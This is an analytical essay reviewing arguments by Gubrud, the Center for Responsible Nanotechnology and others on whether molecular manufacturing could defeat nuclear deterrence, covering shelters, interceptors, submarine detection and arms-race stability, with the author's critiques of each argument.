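The advantage of attacking first also depends on how many shots succeed. Suppose the two sides are equal and every attacking device fires once at a different enemy device. If nine shots in ten succeed, the survivors are outnumbered ten to one. If half succeed, they are outnumbered two to one. If only one in ten succeeds, the attacker has gained almost nothing and started a war against a nearly intact opponent. Gubrud did not estimate this success rate. He noted that small, numerous devices would survive better than large ones, which counts against his conclusion. The technology that fills the sea with sensors also makes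 the targets harder to find and to tell apart from decoys.

According to Gubrud, the United States prepared through the 1950s to launch a massive nuclear first strike if a major war looked inevitable, and it kept that posture even after the Soviet Union had a credible deterrent. This supports his claim that planners take the advantage of striking first seriously. But the United States never launched such a strike, which shows that the advantage does not by itself cause a government to attack.

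### What distance would change

On land, Gubrud expected fast missiles along borders to threaten a neighbour with an enormous blow in the first minutes of a war, but adding more missiles would not push the warning time towards zero. He also considered attackers tunnelling through bedrock to blow up an enemy from below. States would probably claim the rock beneath their territory and build defences in it, creating another front line.

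Keeping forces apart at sea would help for the same reason. If two fleets stayed 1,000 kilometres apart, a missile flying at five kilometres a second would need more than three minutes to cross the gap, and building more missiles would not shorten that time. Rivals could agree on such a boundary in an ocean, but not in low orbit, where satellites circle the planet in about an hour and a half and their paths cross.

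Gubrud accepted that space settlements would one day be dispersed far enough to lie beyond the reach of any reasonable first-strike order, which would reduce the danger somewhat. But he expected that long before then, settlements would belong to countries on Earth and extend their confrontation into space, where weapons act fastest. He criticized people who hoped to leave before the war started, because trying to seize an empire in space might make them its first targets.

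Gubrud also imagined a commander who thinks a war could stay in the oceans and in orbit, away from cities, because each side's nuclear weapons would deter the other from escalating. He agreed that large nuclear arsenals ought to prevent any adventure likely to provoke their use, but he was not sure that the people or machines in charge would stay calm enough for deterrence to work.

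## How was molecular manufacturing supposed to defeat nuclear deterrence?

To defeat nuclear deterrence, a state has to reduce the expected retaliation to a level its leaders would accept, even if it would still suffer some harm. It can do this by destroying the other side's weapons before launch, stopping them in flight, or protecting its own people from those that arrive. The superpowers worked on all three during the Cold War but did not escape mutual assured destruction.

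In a section of *Nanotechnology and International Security* headed "Can nanotechnology break the nuclear stalemate?", Gubrud wrote that it eventually could, provided that nuclear weapons stayed limited in number. That condition looked reasonable in 1997, because the United States and Russia had committed themselves to further cuts and none of the five declared nuclear powers was building as many weapons as it could have. In that section he described shelters, interceptors and covert sabotage. Later in the paper, when he discussed rivals of equal strength, he described sensors that could find missile submarines.

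### Shelters for a whole population

Gubrud acknowledged that nothing solid survives inside a nuclear fireball, so shelters protect people only if they are deep and far apart. He pictured assembler-built machines digging tunnels, active devices absorbing part of the shock wave, and sealed life-support systems that would let people stay below while the surface was radioactive. Each explosion would then kill people within a much smaller radius. Since self-copying machines would supply the equipment, a government could afford to protect everyone.

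The shelters would have to save so many lives that a government could regard a nuclear exchange as survivable. They would not protect the cities above, but a state with self-copying factories might expect to rebuild quickly, so the threat of losing its cities would deter it less.

A government needs little technological lead to dig in its own territory, but it would struggle to hide the work. If a country of 300 million people gave each person 50 cubic metres of underground space, the size of a modest room, its machines would have to remove 15 cubic kilometres of rock, weighing about 40 billion tonnes. Spread ten metres deep, the rubble would cover an area about the size of Greater London.

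Gubrud expected this kind of construction to alarm rivals, so a nuclear power might wait for a crisis and then build the whole system, perhaps in days. A country without nuclear weapons, such as Japan, might feel free to build shelters at any time, and he thought nuclear-armed states might be unable to resist following its example.

Building underground shelters during a crisis would be especially dangerous. Gubrud wanted a transport system that could empty the cities in as little as a few hours, but a long-range missile arrives in about half an hour, so people would have to leave before an attack. A rival that saw a whole country moving underground might conclude that war was coming and launch while most people were still on the road.

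A calmer rival could build more warheads. If 300 million people sheltered in groups of 1,000, there would be 300,000 shelters to hit. Gubrud estimated that a state with American resources could make hundreds of thousands of warheads without nanotechnology, so shelters alone would not protect a country from a rich and determined opponent. They would offer much more protection against a state with a few hundred warheads and no way to build more.

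### Interceptors in almost any number

A missile shield has to be nearly perfect, because a single warhead can do unacceptable damage. The attacker can also "salvage-fuse" its warheads to explode when an interceptor reaches them, which could blast a hole in the shield for the next warhead. Gubrud accepted both points but expected molecular manufacturing to make interceptors small, capable and available in almost any quantity.

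Adding interceptors helps a great deal if they fail independently of one another. Suppose each has a 90 percent chance of stopping its target. If the defender fires one interceptor at each of 1,000 warheads, about 100 warheads get through. If it fires four at each, there is about a 90 percent chance that none gets through. Against a million warheads, it would need seven at each for the same result. Because the number of interceptors needed per warhead rises slowly as the attacker adds warheads, a state with self-copying factories could keep up with almost any ordinary nuclear build-up.

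In practice, failures often have a common cause. A decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool every other interceptor of the same design, in which case firing seven instead of four makes no difference. Gubrud partly allowed for this by calling for "varied types" of interceptor, but he claimed only that they could significantly thin out a limited missile attack. A government would need a much better shield before it risked its cities, and it would have to trust the shield without having tested it against a full-scale attack.

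Putting large numbers of machines into orbit no longer sounds far-fetched. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, compare the Iridium communication satellites of the late 1990s, at about $50 million each, with SpaceX's Starlink satellites, at about $250,000. By April 2024, SpaceX had more than 5,800 Starlink satellites operating. The same fall in cost helps the side that relies on retaliation. Fetter and Sankaran point out that a state could replace its few early-warning and military communication satellites with large constellations, which would be harder for an attacker to disable.

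An opponent could also avoid the shield by delivering warheads underwater. Russia has built a submarine, the *Belgorod*, to launch Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-armed torpedo that Stefanick (2025) describes in *Undersea nuclear forces*. Missile interceptors would be useless against this torpedo. A leading state would therefore have to finish its shield before an opponent improved its missiles or found another way to deliver its warheads.

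### Sabotage by insect-sized machines

Gubrud thought a state that stopped developing its technology and relied on a large nuclear arsenal might suddenly become vulnerable to attacks it had never imagined. In his example, a rival would smuggle in machines as small as tiny insects to spy on the weapons and then disable them all at an appointed moment. The victim might lose its arsenal with few deaths on either side.

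This method assumes the largest lead of the four. The machines would have to reach nearly every weapon, stay hidden until the attack and then work together. The attacker could not rehearse on the real weapons without risking discovery, so it would have to stake its cities on machines never tried against them.

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) give reasons to doubt that even a very advanced attacker could disable a whole arsenal. Their *Lawfare* article is about artificial intelligence, but several of its points apply to any technology. Nuclear weapons are simple by modern standards, and the first ones contained no computing equipment. Missiles use microprocessors but can work with 1950s technology. American warheads are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly, and the United States divides them among land-based missiles, bombers and submarines.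 Goldstein and Salib accept that an attacker might instead hack the systems that transmit launch orders.

Simplicity protects a weapon better against hackers than against machines that can physically reach it. The defender's main advantage against such machines is that it controls its own bases and can seal and search them. But it would still have to know what to look for, and a state a generation behind in technology might not.

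Gubrud also worried about what would happen if the victim found one of the machines. Governments have traditionally not treated peacetime spying as a reason for a nuclear strike. But a government that found a tiny machine in a missile base might be unable to tell whether it was there to spy or to attack. Gubrud wrote that the discovery could be the country's last warning before it was irreversibly disarmed. Its leaders might decide to launch while they still could. A failed infiltration could therefore provoke the retaliation it was supposed to prevent, which would give an attacker that understood the risk a good reason not to try.

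### Sensors that leave submarines nowhere to hide

Even if the other methods worked against land-based missiles and bombers, submarines could still retaliate. Gubrud claimed that swarms of tiny sensors would find them, but only if the arms build-up had reached saturation and the submarines were in waters where their owner could not keep the enemy's sensors out.

With present technology, finding a submarine depends heavily on chance. Stefanick explains why by imagining a searcher with an error-free sensor. The searcher can sweep an area in strips and be certain of finding a stationary submarine, but a moving submarine may enter water already searched. A 95 percent chance of finding the moving submarine takes about three times as long as the single sweep, a 99 percent chance takes more than four times as long, and the chance never reaches 100 percent.

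An attacker has to find the whole fleet. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines. If all twelve were at sea and the attacker had a 95 percent chance of finding each one, it would have only a 54 percent chance of finding them all. At 99 percent each, it would still have an 11 percent chance of missing at least one. It would also have to track the submarines it had found while it looked for the rest.

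Real sensors set to pick up faint signals also report noise as submarines, and a tracking system can link these false reports into tracks of vessels that do not exist. According to Stefanick, the system can break down when false alarms become dense enough, even with unlimited computing power. The submarine's owner can also make tracking harder with jamming and decoys.

Submarines have not always been safe, however. During the Cold War, American attack submarines could follow Soviet missile submarines from port. Stefanick quotes David Jeremiah, the admiral who later praised molecular manufacturing at the Foresight conference, as saying the Americans could "know exactly where they were". Stefanick thinks the United States is unlikely to regain such an advantage over Russia or China because their submarines are becoming quieter. In 2009 a British and a French nuclear-powered submarine collided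 in the Atlantic.

Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, also concludes that new technology is highly unlikely to threaten missile submarines in the coming decades. Sanchez gave the reasons in the abstract of an earlier MIT seminar, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*. Quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors do not address the problems that limit detection now, while lasers and sensors in space would need advances far beyond what seems plausible. AI helps to pick out submarines in sonar recordings, but the improvement so far looks gradual.

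*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) explains that satellites have trouble detecting submerged objects because sunlight fades rapidly below about 30 metres and radar gets almost no echo from them. The sensors therefore have to be in the water, where communication is difficult. In Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026), Bruce Jones and David Victor conclude that physics, for now, keeps the seas far from transparent. O'Connor's *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (2026) quotes Jones on the "basic problems of physics" that limit underwater drones' range, speed and communication.

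Some researchers disagree. ANU Reporter's *Progress in detection tech could render submarines useless by the 2050s* describes a study in which scientists at the Australian National University judged that the oceans would probably become transparent in most circumstances. Their 75 percent probability is a structured judgment rather than a measurement, because they used software that intelligence analysts use to combine evidence when data are poor and experts disagree. Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering at City St George's in London, likewise argues that the submarine "will no longer move unseen".

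Today's limits may also be a poor guide to the 2040s. In *AI and International Security* (2026), Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI imagine, as an illustration rather than a prediction, that AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040, before the last Columbia-class submarine had begun its first deployment, the field would have made about as much progress as it would have made in a century at the old rate.

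Gubrud's case differs from all of these because it assumes more sensors than anyone can build today. If one side spread a billion tonnes of one-kilogram devices evenly through the oceans, as in the earlier example, they would be about 110 metres apart. A missile submarine is close to 170 metres long, so it would always be within about 100 metres of a sensor. At that distance, a sensor might detect the submarine's wake or its slight distortion of the Earth's magnetic field, which Stefanick says is detectable only nearby. Even with only a million tonnes, the devices would be about 1.1 kilometres apart.

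More sensors would also produce more false alarms. If a trillion sensors each made one mistake a year, they would send about 32,000 false reports every second. Neighbouring sensors could remove many of these by comparing results, since a real submarine would set off several of them in sequence. They would be close enough to pass messages by sound or light, which would ease the communication problem that Jones describes. But they would still need power for months or years at sea, and Gubrud did not explain how they would get it. Molecular manufacturing could also produce huge numbers of decoys.

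A country could try to keep the sensors away from its submarines. Russia and China already keep their missile submarines in "bastions", waters close to home that they can guard with aircraft, ships, mines and seabed sensors. American submarines hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean, which nobody could easily clear of tiny sensors. If the sensors worked, the United States might have to move its submarines into guarded waters too, giving up the open ocean that now makes them so hard to find.

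A defender has the advantage in waters it guards if its technology is good enough. Stefanick models two simultaneous searches, in which the intruder looks for the missile submarine and the defender's sensors look for the intruder. If the defender's sensors are three times as likely as the intruder's to detect their target in any given hour, the defender will find the intruder first about three times out of four. Stefanick expects protection to improve faster than the threat over the next twenty years, because a state can install and maintain equipment more easily near its own coast. That forecast depends on the rivals' technology advancing roughly in parallel. A state without molecular manufacturing would be much less likely to clear its waters of an enemy that had it.

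### How a threatened nuclear power could respond

Gubrud expected a state that was falling behind to act before these systems appeared. The simplest response was to build more nuclear weapons. He put total production since 1945 at about 125,000 warheads and thought either superpower could have made several times as many without an intolerable burden on its economy. A state such as China or India could reach tens of thousands in about a decade with ordinary technology.

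This fits well with his timetable, in which the race for the assembler takes five years and the winner finishes only a few years ahead. A nuclear power that began the decade-long build-up of its arsenal at the start of the race could be halfway through when its rival completed the first assembler, and most of the way through when it completed its own. The leader would also need time to turn a first assembler into a working shield or a fleet of sensors.

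Gubrud found it easy to imagine states with molecular manufacturing making "a swift buildup to warhead counts in the millions". The buildup might not be very swift, because the warheads would still need uranium or plutonium, and molecular machines can rearrange atoms but cannot turn one element into another. The machines could, however, help build the mines and plants that supply these materials.

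Radiation gave nuclear weapons another advantage. Gubrud thought nanosystems, especially early ones, would probably be very sensitive to it. Designers could make them more tolerant by sacrificing a good deal of performance, but probably not tolerant enough to withstand weapons designed to spread heavy radioactive contamination. A state could use such weapons to make whole regions deadly to an enemy's machines and, in Gubrud's words, "incidentally, life". A nuclear power that had lost the technology race might therefore still be able to destroy its rival's nanosystems.

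Goldstein and Salib also consider several ways a state could make its existing weapons harder to neutralise. As far as the public knows, only the president can order an American nuclear launch, so killing the president might delay retaliation. The government could give launch authority to more people, or build a "dead hand" system that would launch the weapons automatically unless someone kept sending it coded orders not to. A weaker state could threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory, in the hope of causing a nuclear winter that would harm the attacker too. A missile shield could not stop this, because the weapons would not need to be launched.

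Nuclear winter might be less of a threat to the power that Gubrud imagined. It kills mainly by ruining harvests, and a country with sealed shelters might also have factories able to build enormous indoor farms. Its leaders would still be taking a huge gamble, since nobody has tested whether a whole society could live that way.

Each of these measures makes a war by accident or unauthorised launch more likely, as Goldstein and Salib acknowledge, so a state could preserve its deterrent and still be in greater danger. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes the same dilemma in the debate over automated nuclear systems. Supporters say new weapons leave so little time to respond that only automatic retaliation can be relied on. Critics answer that automation is itself highly dangerous and likely to undermine stability.

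### Disarming a laggard and living with an equal

Gubrud made two different arguments about deterrence. They are easy to mistake for one because they appear only a few sentences apart in the abstract of *Nanotechnology and International Security*.

He argued that a state far enough ahead could disarm every rival. He thought an advanced nanotechnic power with shelters, interceptors and weapons for attacking nuclear forces could probably disarm even the United States of 1997 "with assured impunity". But he called such scenarios "Strangelovian" because they assume that one side races ahead while the other stays "stagnant and complacent". He did not find it plausible that any nation would ever have so large an advantage.

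He also argued that equally advanced rivals could not keep a stable peace. This argument rests on the speed of self-copying factories and on the advantage of striking first when opposing forces share the same sea or orbit. It does not require a working shield or any way to escape retaliation.

Gubrud's famous conclusion that "deterrence will become obsolete" concerns rivals of equal strength. He argued that rivals armed with nanotechnology could not maintain a stable armed peace, not that nuclear weapons would stop working. Elsewhere in the paper, he wrote that large numbers of nuclear weapons ought to be a sufficient deterrent, and that a new balance of terror with up to millions of warheads would be "still perhaps unstable". He left the "perhaps" out of his conclusion. His evidence supports the more modest claim that deterrence would become more dangerous to rely on and more likely to fail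 in a crisis.

The two arguments affect each other. Gubrud thought rivals would fear a disarming attack even if nobody could carry one out, and he called this the most compelling reason to expect an arms race. Sensors for finding submarines could matter to both arguments. They might help one side disarm the other if only that side had them, but if both did, each might fear losing its submarines first and have more reason to attack early.

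A government that fears a rival far ahead in molecular manufacturing can protect itself by catching up or by keeping a large nuclear arsenal. Neither helps if it fears a confrontation between equals, because catching up creates that confrontation and a larger arsenal ready to fire at short notice adds to the ways a war could start. Gubrud wanted nuclear disarmament and a shared international security system, which makes sense if equals are the greater danger. But disarmament would also keep the number of nuclear weapons limited, and he thought a leader might be able to overcome a limited number. He admitted that nuclear weapons might help to stabilise a nanotechnic confrontation, but still called getting rid of them urgent.

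A leading state might also gain a great deal without defeating nuclear deterrence. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States could not credibly threaten nuclear war over it. They expect a state with far better conventional forces to win such wars without attacking its nuclear rivals' home territory. A state with molecular manufacturing might similarly be able to take over disputed seabed or useful orbits. Its rivals would still have all their warheads, but they would have to decide whether to use them over these losses.

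### Could cheap precision weapons help nuclear disarmament?

Umbrello and Baum think molecular manufacturing could make nuclear weapons less important in a much more welcome way. They write that most states have been moving towards precise weapons with a small explosive yield, which can hit a military target with fewer civilian deaths but are expensive. If molecular manufacturing made these weapons cheap, the United States and Russia might be more willing to give up their nuclear arsenals, and other countries could eventually follow. States might then deter one another without risking a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and could cause widespread famine. Umbrello and Baum compare the possible benefit with that of solving climate change.

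They also doubt that an arms race is inevitable. Only ten of roughly 200 countries have ever built nuclear weapons, and only two of those ran an open-ended race. This is a good reason not to assume that every country would join in. But those two were the strongest rivals of their time, which is the case that worried Gubrud. The cost and difficulty of making nuclear weapons also helped keep other countries out, and self-copying factories would remove much of that cost.

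Umbrello and Baum accept that governments might use precise weapons more readily than nuclear ones. They worry more about terrorists and rogue states, which could build powerful arsenals small enough to hide, although better sensors might help other countries find them. The harm from such groups might cancel out the benefit of disarmament. Umbrello and Baum tentatively expect the overall military effect to be good, partly because few groups want to cause global destruction.

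A weapon precise enough to replace a nuclear warhead may also be able to destroy one in its silo, which is a problem for their hopeful case. Fetter and Sankaran warn that combinations of new technologies could let states find and track submarines, mobile missile launchers and bombers, which would weaken deterrence and encourage an arms race. A country behind in precision weapons would then have more reason to keep or enlarge its nuclear arsenal.

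Conventional weapons might also be a weaker deterrent against a country with self-copying factories, because it could replace a bombed power station or port in weeks. Cheap precision weapons seem most likely to help disarmament if rivals have similar numbers of them, keep them far apart and can check that neither side is preparing to use them against nuclear forces. Molecular manufacturing would not provide these conditions, so governments would have to negotiate them.

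## What did the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology add?

Gubrud wrote for a conference of people who already followed molecular manufacturing. From 2003, CRN took many of the same warnings to a wider public. It also argued that trade and nuclear deterrence would no longer prevent war, compared molecular weapons with nuclear ones point by point, and described a world in which a single power denies everyone else the technology.

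### A small think tank with an urgent message

Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) in December 2002. Its first press release (Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, 2003) described Treder, its president, as a business professional who had worked in management at technology and communications companies. Phoenix was an inventor and entrepreneur who had published on nanomedicine and nanomanufacturing. CRN was based in New York and affiliated with World Care, an international non-profit. Neither founder listed a background in military strategy, and Phoenix said they saw their role as mainly educational.

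Treder (2008) wrote in *CRN at Five Years Old* that CRN's warnings about the dangers of molecular manufacturing had drawn more attention than any of its other positions, although by then it had moved its expected date for nanofactories back by about five years.

Phoenix made the first version of the military case in "Molecular Manufacturing: Start Planning" (2003), published in the Federation of American Scientists' *Public Interest Report*. He concluded that because nanofactories could cheaply build more nanofactories, no country or company could risk letting a competitor control the technology. New weapons would appear quickly, leaving governments less chance to observe them and less idea of what an enemy might have next. If one side gained a temporary advantage, "many factors" would tempt it to strike. He thought the likely result was either global domination or a series of increasingly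 destructive wars.

Phoenix did not list these factors or explain how an attacker would deal with nuclear retaliation. He gave more support to the idea that many countries would take part. He thought a successful programme might cost billions of dollars in 2003 but only $100 million a decade later, which many companies and nations could afford. He showed no calculation behind the figures, but a fall in cost is plausible because better microscopes and computer simulations make the research cheaper for everybody.

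### Trade and deterrence failing together

Treder put the argument in a broader political context in "War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology" (2005), an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He wrote that mutual assured destruction and the growing dependence of nations on one another had prevented a third world war, and he thought molecular manufacturing would weaken both.

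A country that could make its own goods from local materials and run on its own solar power would need few imports, so it would have less reason to stay on good terms with its suppliers. Treder also expected the transition to be dangerous. China relied on more than $40 billion of foreign investment a year, and he thought violent struggles might break out there once foreigners stopped buying Chinese goods.

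Gubrud had already argued in *Nanotechnology and International Security* that local production would remove a common interest in world order. Treder added to this argument by pairing that loss with the failure of deterrence. Nuclear programmes need large research efforts and heavy industry, which other governments can track. A state with nanofactories could hide its work more easily and turn a finished design into vast numbers of weapons overnight, so its neighbours would have little idea how strong it might soon be. Treder admitted that this uncertainty could make governments cautious, but he thought it could also tempt them to attack first.

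This explains why states with molecular weapons might struggle to create a new balance of terror, but it does not show that the existing nuclear balance would collapse. A government that cannot count its rival's nanofactories can still retaliate with its own submarines, and Treder did not explain what would stop it.

Phoenix and Treder developed the same case in their chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). They gave three reasons why a molecular arms race might be less stable than the Cold War. It would probably have many participants instead of two. The capability would be cheap and easy to hide. And the balance of power would shift quickly, which would cause distrust.

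Phoenix and Treder's most vivid example of concealment was a "starter" nanofactory that someone could smuggle more easily than a stick of gum. Hiding what it produced could be much harder. They estimated that manufacturing would take about 200 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of product. A million tonnes of weapons would therefore take 200 terawatt-hours, more than half the electricity Britain uses in a year. A large power station could supply the energy for a thousand tonnes in about eight days, and a government might well manage to conceal that. A small surprise arsenal would therefore be easier to hide than the enormous ones in Gubrud's arms race.

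The evidence on trade is thinner. Phoenix and Treder supported their claim that trading partners rarely attack each other by citing a 1996 article in *Defense Issues* and a web article on globalization. They also described economic dependence as a restraint that emerged after the Soviet Union collapsed. But this means that deterrence had worked without it for decades, since the superpowers traded very little with each other. Trade also failed to prevent Britain and Germany, which were major trading partners, from going to war in 1914.

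Treder considered whether self-sufficiency might remove some causes of war, such as competition for imported oil, but rejected the idea. Phoenix wrote in 2006 that abundance might reduce the desire for war if people distributed resources wisely.

Phoenix and Treder had a better argument about what an attacker gains and loses by fighting. They wrote that a country may now profit more from trading with an intact neighbour than from owning a ruined one. The ruins would matter less if the victor could rebuild cheaply. Robot soldiers would also spare the attacker's troops, which could make its citizens less reluctant to start a war. These are good reasons to expect more wars against weak countries, but they apply much less to a war with a nuclear power, because retaliation would kill people in the attacker's home country.

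### How molecular weapons compare with nuclear ones

Phoenix made the comparison in "Military Implications of Molecular Manufacturing" (2006), an article for the web portal Nanotechnology Now. He warned that six decades without nuclear war did not prove that people could manage terrible weapons, because on several occasions a single person or a lucky event had prevented a nuclear attack. He expected a molecular arms race to be less stable than the nuclear one, for the reasons in this table.

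| | Nuclear weapons | Molecularly manufactured weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Hard to design and build | Easy to build |
| Testing | Easy for others to monitor | Often easy to conceal |
| Damage | Indiscriminate and lasting | Relatively easy to control and deactivate |
| Obsolescence | Slow | Very rapid |
| Civilian use | Almost none | Nearly every design is dual-use, and police use is common |
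| Stockpiling and use | Easier to stockpile than to use | Easier to use than to stockpile |

Once a state has a working nanofactory and a finished design, a molecular weapon is easier to build than a nuclear one, because the factory does the rest. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which few countries can produce. Designing a molecular weapon could still be difficult. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Phoenix and Treder wrote that it is a lot easier to paste a motor into a computer design than to control that motor in a real robot. They expected software to take most of the effort of developing smart weapons. A state that stole the finished files could skip this work, so a weapon that was very hard for the first country to develop might be very easy for the second.

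**Testing.** Governments can detect an underground nuclear explosion from its seismic waves, but a country does not always need to test a weapon before using it. The United States had never tested the design of the uranium bomb it dropped on Hiroshima. Engineers could test a small molecular weapon indoors, as Phoenix suggested, but they could not test how millions of them would perform against an alert enemy, which is what a government would most need to know before attacking a great power.

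Weapons that their owner can aim precisely and switch off are easier to justify using, which supports Phoenix's view that the threshold for war would fall. But this control does not guarantee that a war would stay limited. In the same Nanotechnology Now article, Phoenix shared Gubrud's view that intermingled forces would be unstable. Whether a clash between them spread might depend on how people had programmed the machines. He also warned that a serious breach of electronic security might destroy one side's military capacity. An enemy could try to use the commands that switch the weapons off.

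Molecular weapons might become obsolete much faster than nuclear weapons. The American B61 nuclear bomb entered service in the 1960s, and modernised versions are still in the arsenal. In an essay in the same issue of Nanotechnology Now, the futurist Brian Wang noted that the United States took about five years and billions of dollars to produce one prototype of a new fighter jet. He expected designers with nanofactories to build and test a new design in hours. The difference would be smaller if software took most of the effort. Rapid change could also make war less likely at times, because a government that expects better weapons next month has a reason to wait.

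In 2006, Phoenix overstated how much nuclear technology and molecular manufacturing differ in their civilian uses. Bombs have almost no peaceful use, but the plants that enrich uranium for them can also make reactor fuel, and inspectors have struggled with that overlap for decades. His 2003 argument, in the Federation of American Scientists' report, is sounder. There he listed power generation and cancer treatment among the uses of nuclear technology, but argued that it has few enough uses for a fairly small international effort to control it, whereas a nanofactory could make almost anything.

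Less exotic technologies already raise this problem. Montgomery (2020), in *Double or Nothing?*, warned that the unchecked spread of dual-use technologies such as additive manufacturing (3D printing) and artificial intelligence may threaten strategic stability. Private companies have done most of the rapid development of these technologies in the United States and allied countries. Controlling nanofactories would probably also mean regulating civilian industry.

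**Stockpiling and use.** This row is right about nuclear weapons, since states have built tens of thousands and used two in war. Precise weapons that police also carried would certainly be easier to use, but there is no obvious reason why cheap, light ones would be hard to store. Treder had written a year earlier that countries could inexpensively stockpile huge numbers of them. Phoenix may have meant that a stockpile would soon be out of date, in which case this row mostly repeats the one on obsolescence.

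The comparison is useful mainly for thinking about arms control and how readily governments would use the new weapons. It has no bearing on whether a country that used them against a nuclear power could escape retaliation.

### War with a nuclear power

Phoenix dealt with retaliation in two sentences of the same Nanotechnology Now article. He expected a state with molecular manufacturing to defeat a conventionally armed country quickly and decisively, and to do the same to a nuclear power if politics or missile defences stopped that power from using its weapons. If that power did use them, he expected self-contained nanofactories spread around the attacker's country to let the attacker survive, keep fighting and rebuild rapidly.

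The claim about a quick victory is close to true by definition, since a nuclear power that cannot use its nuclear weapons has to fight as a conventional one. Preventing their use is the hard part. Gubrud had at least described shelters, interceptors and sabotage and discussed their weaknesses. Phoenix did not say how effective a missile defence would have to be, or why politics would stop a government facing conquest from using its nuclear weapons.

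He had a stronger case for industrial recovery. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he and Treder speculated that a nanofactory might duplicate itself and all its supporting infrastructure in as little as a few days. If doubling took three days, a single surviving one-kilogram factory could grow into a million tonnes of factories in 90 days. If a thousand tonnes survived, reaching the same total would take a month. Nuclear planners have long assumed that destroying an enemy's industry would cripple the enemy for years, and dispersed factories would undermine that assumption. Fallout could slow the recovery, however. Gubrud expected early nanosystems to be very sensitive to radiation.

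But even if nanofactories let a country rebuild its industry, they could not bring back the people it lost. Phoenix himself thought civilians would be almost impossible to protect from a determined attack unless they lived behind a nearly airtight barrier, which would become more expensive and less reliable as it grew. His argument shows how a state might keep fighting after a nuclear exchange, but it gives a government that cares about its citizens little reason to risk one.

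A government that cared less about its citizens would be harder to deter. Phoenix wrote that deterrence works only when the opponent has a comparable amount to lose, and that it may fail when two sides have very different resources and value them differently. He was only partly right, because a state with little to lose is hard to deter but can still deter a rich opponent with much to lose. The most worrying case his argument supports is a dictator with secure shelters and dispersed factories, who might fear retaliation less than an elected government would.

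### Pizarro and the Incas

In March 2006, CRN released a collection of essays by contributors including Robert Freitas, J. Storrs Hall and the novelist David Brin (*New nanotechnology analysis*, 2006). Treder's essay, *Nano-Guns, Nano-Germs, and Nano-Steel* (2006), compared a future molecular war with the Spanish conquest of the Inca empire. It took the story from Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*. In 1532, the conquistador Francisco Pizarro and 169 men overwhelmed an army of 80,000 in a day.

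Diamond's explanation included guns, steel weapons, horses, disease, ships, centralized political organization and writing. Treder sorted these into five kinds of advantage: weapons, physical fitness, transport, command and communications. He thought that if molecular manufacturing could provide a large lead in all five, an attacker might conquer the United States as easily as Pizarro had beaten the Incas. He also wrote that no nation without the technology could resist a foe that had it, "no matter how small or weak in conventional terms".

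The example shows that superior numbers can matter little against unfamiliar technology, but it leaves out the main obstacle, nuclear retaliation. The Incas could not hurt Spain, while the United States could destroy any attacker's cities within about an hour. Treder's essay never mentions nuclear weapons. For his sweeping claim about small attackers, he cited only Phoenix's 2003 article, which predicts an overwhelming advantage in conventional conflicts but does not explain how a small state would avoid nuclear retaliation.

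The conquest of the Inca Empire also took much more than one day. A civil war had just divided the empire, Pizarro captured its ruler in an ambush, and he later relied on local allies. The last Inca stronghold held out until 1572. A modern attacker might likewise win the first battle quickly and then face years of resistance, especially if nanofactories had spread among the population.

### Would a few months' lead be decisive?

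Gubrud doubted that anyone would get far enough ahead to disarm the rest. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Phoenix and Treder answered that this was unclear. They thought even a few months' lead might be decisive if the leader had prepared to design weapons quickly. If the leader's capacity doubled every three days and nothing limited its growth, a three-month lead would allow 30 doublings, or about a billionfold advantage. Energy and materials would limit growth long before then, and the leader might spend much of the three months writing software.

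They then argued that molecular manufacturing could lead to pre-emptive war. If every state believes that a small lead is decisive, the first to develop the technology will attack at once to stop the others. A state that completes a nanofactory without being attacked can therefore conclude that nobody else has one yet. It also knows that others soon will, so it strikes immediately. They thought the war could end in mutual destruction or a global dictatorship.

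The reasoning fails if a state could have developed the technology first without attacking its rivals. It might keep its success secret, fail to notice a rival's programme, or decide that nuclear retaliation made an attack too risky. The United States, for example, did not use its early atomic monopoly to stop the Soviet programme.

CRN's own fiction contains a good counterexample to the reasoning of the 2008 chapter. "Secret Military Development", the first of eight scenarios by a CRN working group, appeared in Nanowerk's *Secret military nanotechnology development* (2007). After terrorists use 3D-printed drones against American cities, the United States starts a secret programme and has a working molecular factory by February 2017. The president keeps the factory secret, and the government uses it to build surveillance devices, including millions deployed at home. China has been working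 in secret since 2012 and succeeds in early 2020. By the chapter's reasoning, China should conclude that it is first because no one has attacked it, but it is three years behind the United States.

That August, China invades North Korea and disarms it in the "Six-Minute War". Kim Jong Il orders a nuclear missile attack on South Korea, but swarms of small aircraft destroy the missiles on the ground. Other countries are shocked but eventually applaud.

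This scenario is CRN's most concrete picture of molecular weapons defeating a nuclear deterrent, but North Korea was an easy target. When the scenario appeared in 2007, the country had carried out one nuclear test and had no missile submarines at sea. Swarms that could reach all of its launch sites in minutes might still miss most of the American or Russian arsenal. China and the United States both have the technology by the end of the scenario, but they do not go to war with each other.

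The authors called the scenarios fiction, not predictions. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Nano Tomorrows* series invited readers to compare several futures and look for policies that would work in more than one. Read this way, the story is useful for showing how secrecy could lead a government to misjudge its position, but it is not evidence that the Six-Minute War could happen.

### One power that stops all the others

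Phoenix thought he could see one stable outcome, in which a single power would deploy enough sensors and weapons to prevent anyone else from developing molecular manufacturing. In the Nanotechnology Now article, he wrote that this power would probably have to oppress civilians and cripple industry and science, because any capable laboratory might build a nanofactory. Only internal opponents could threaten it, and its near-absolute power and permanent need for repression would probably lead to "disastrous corruption".

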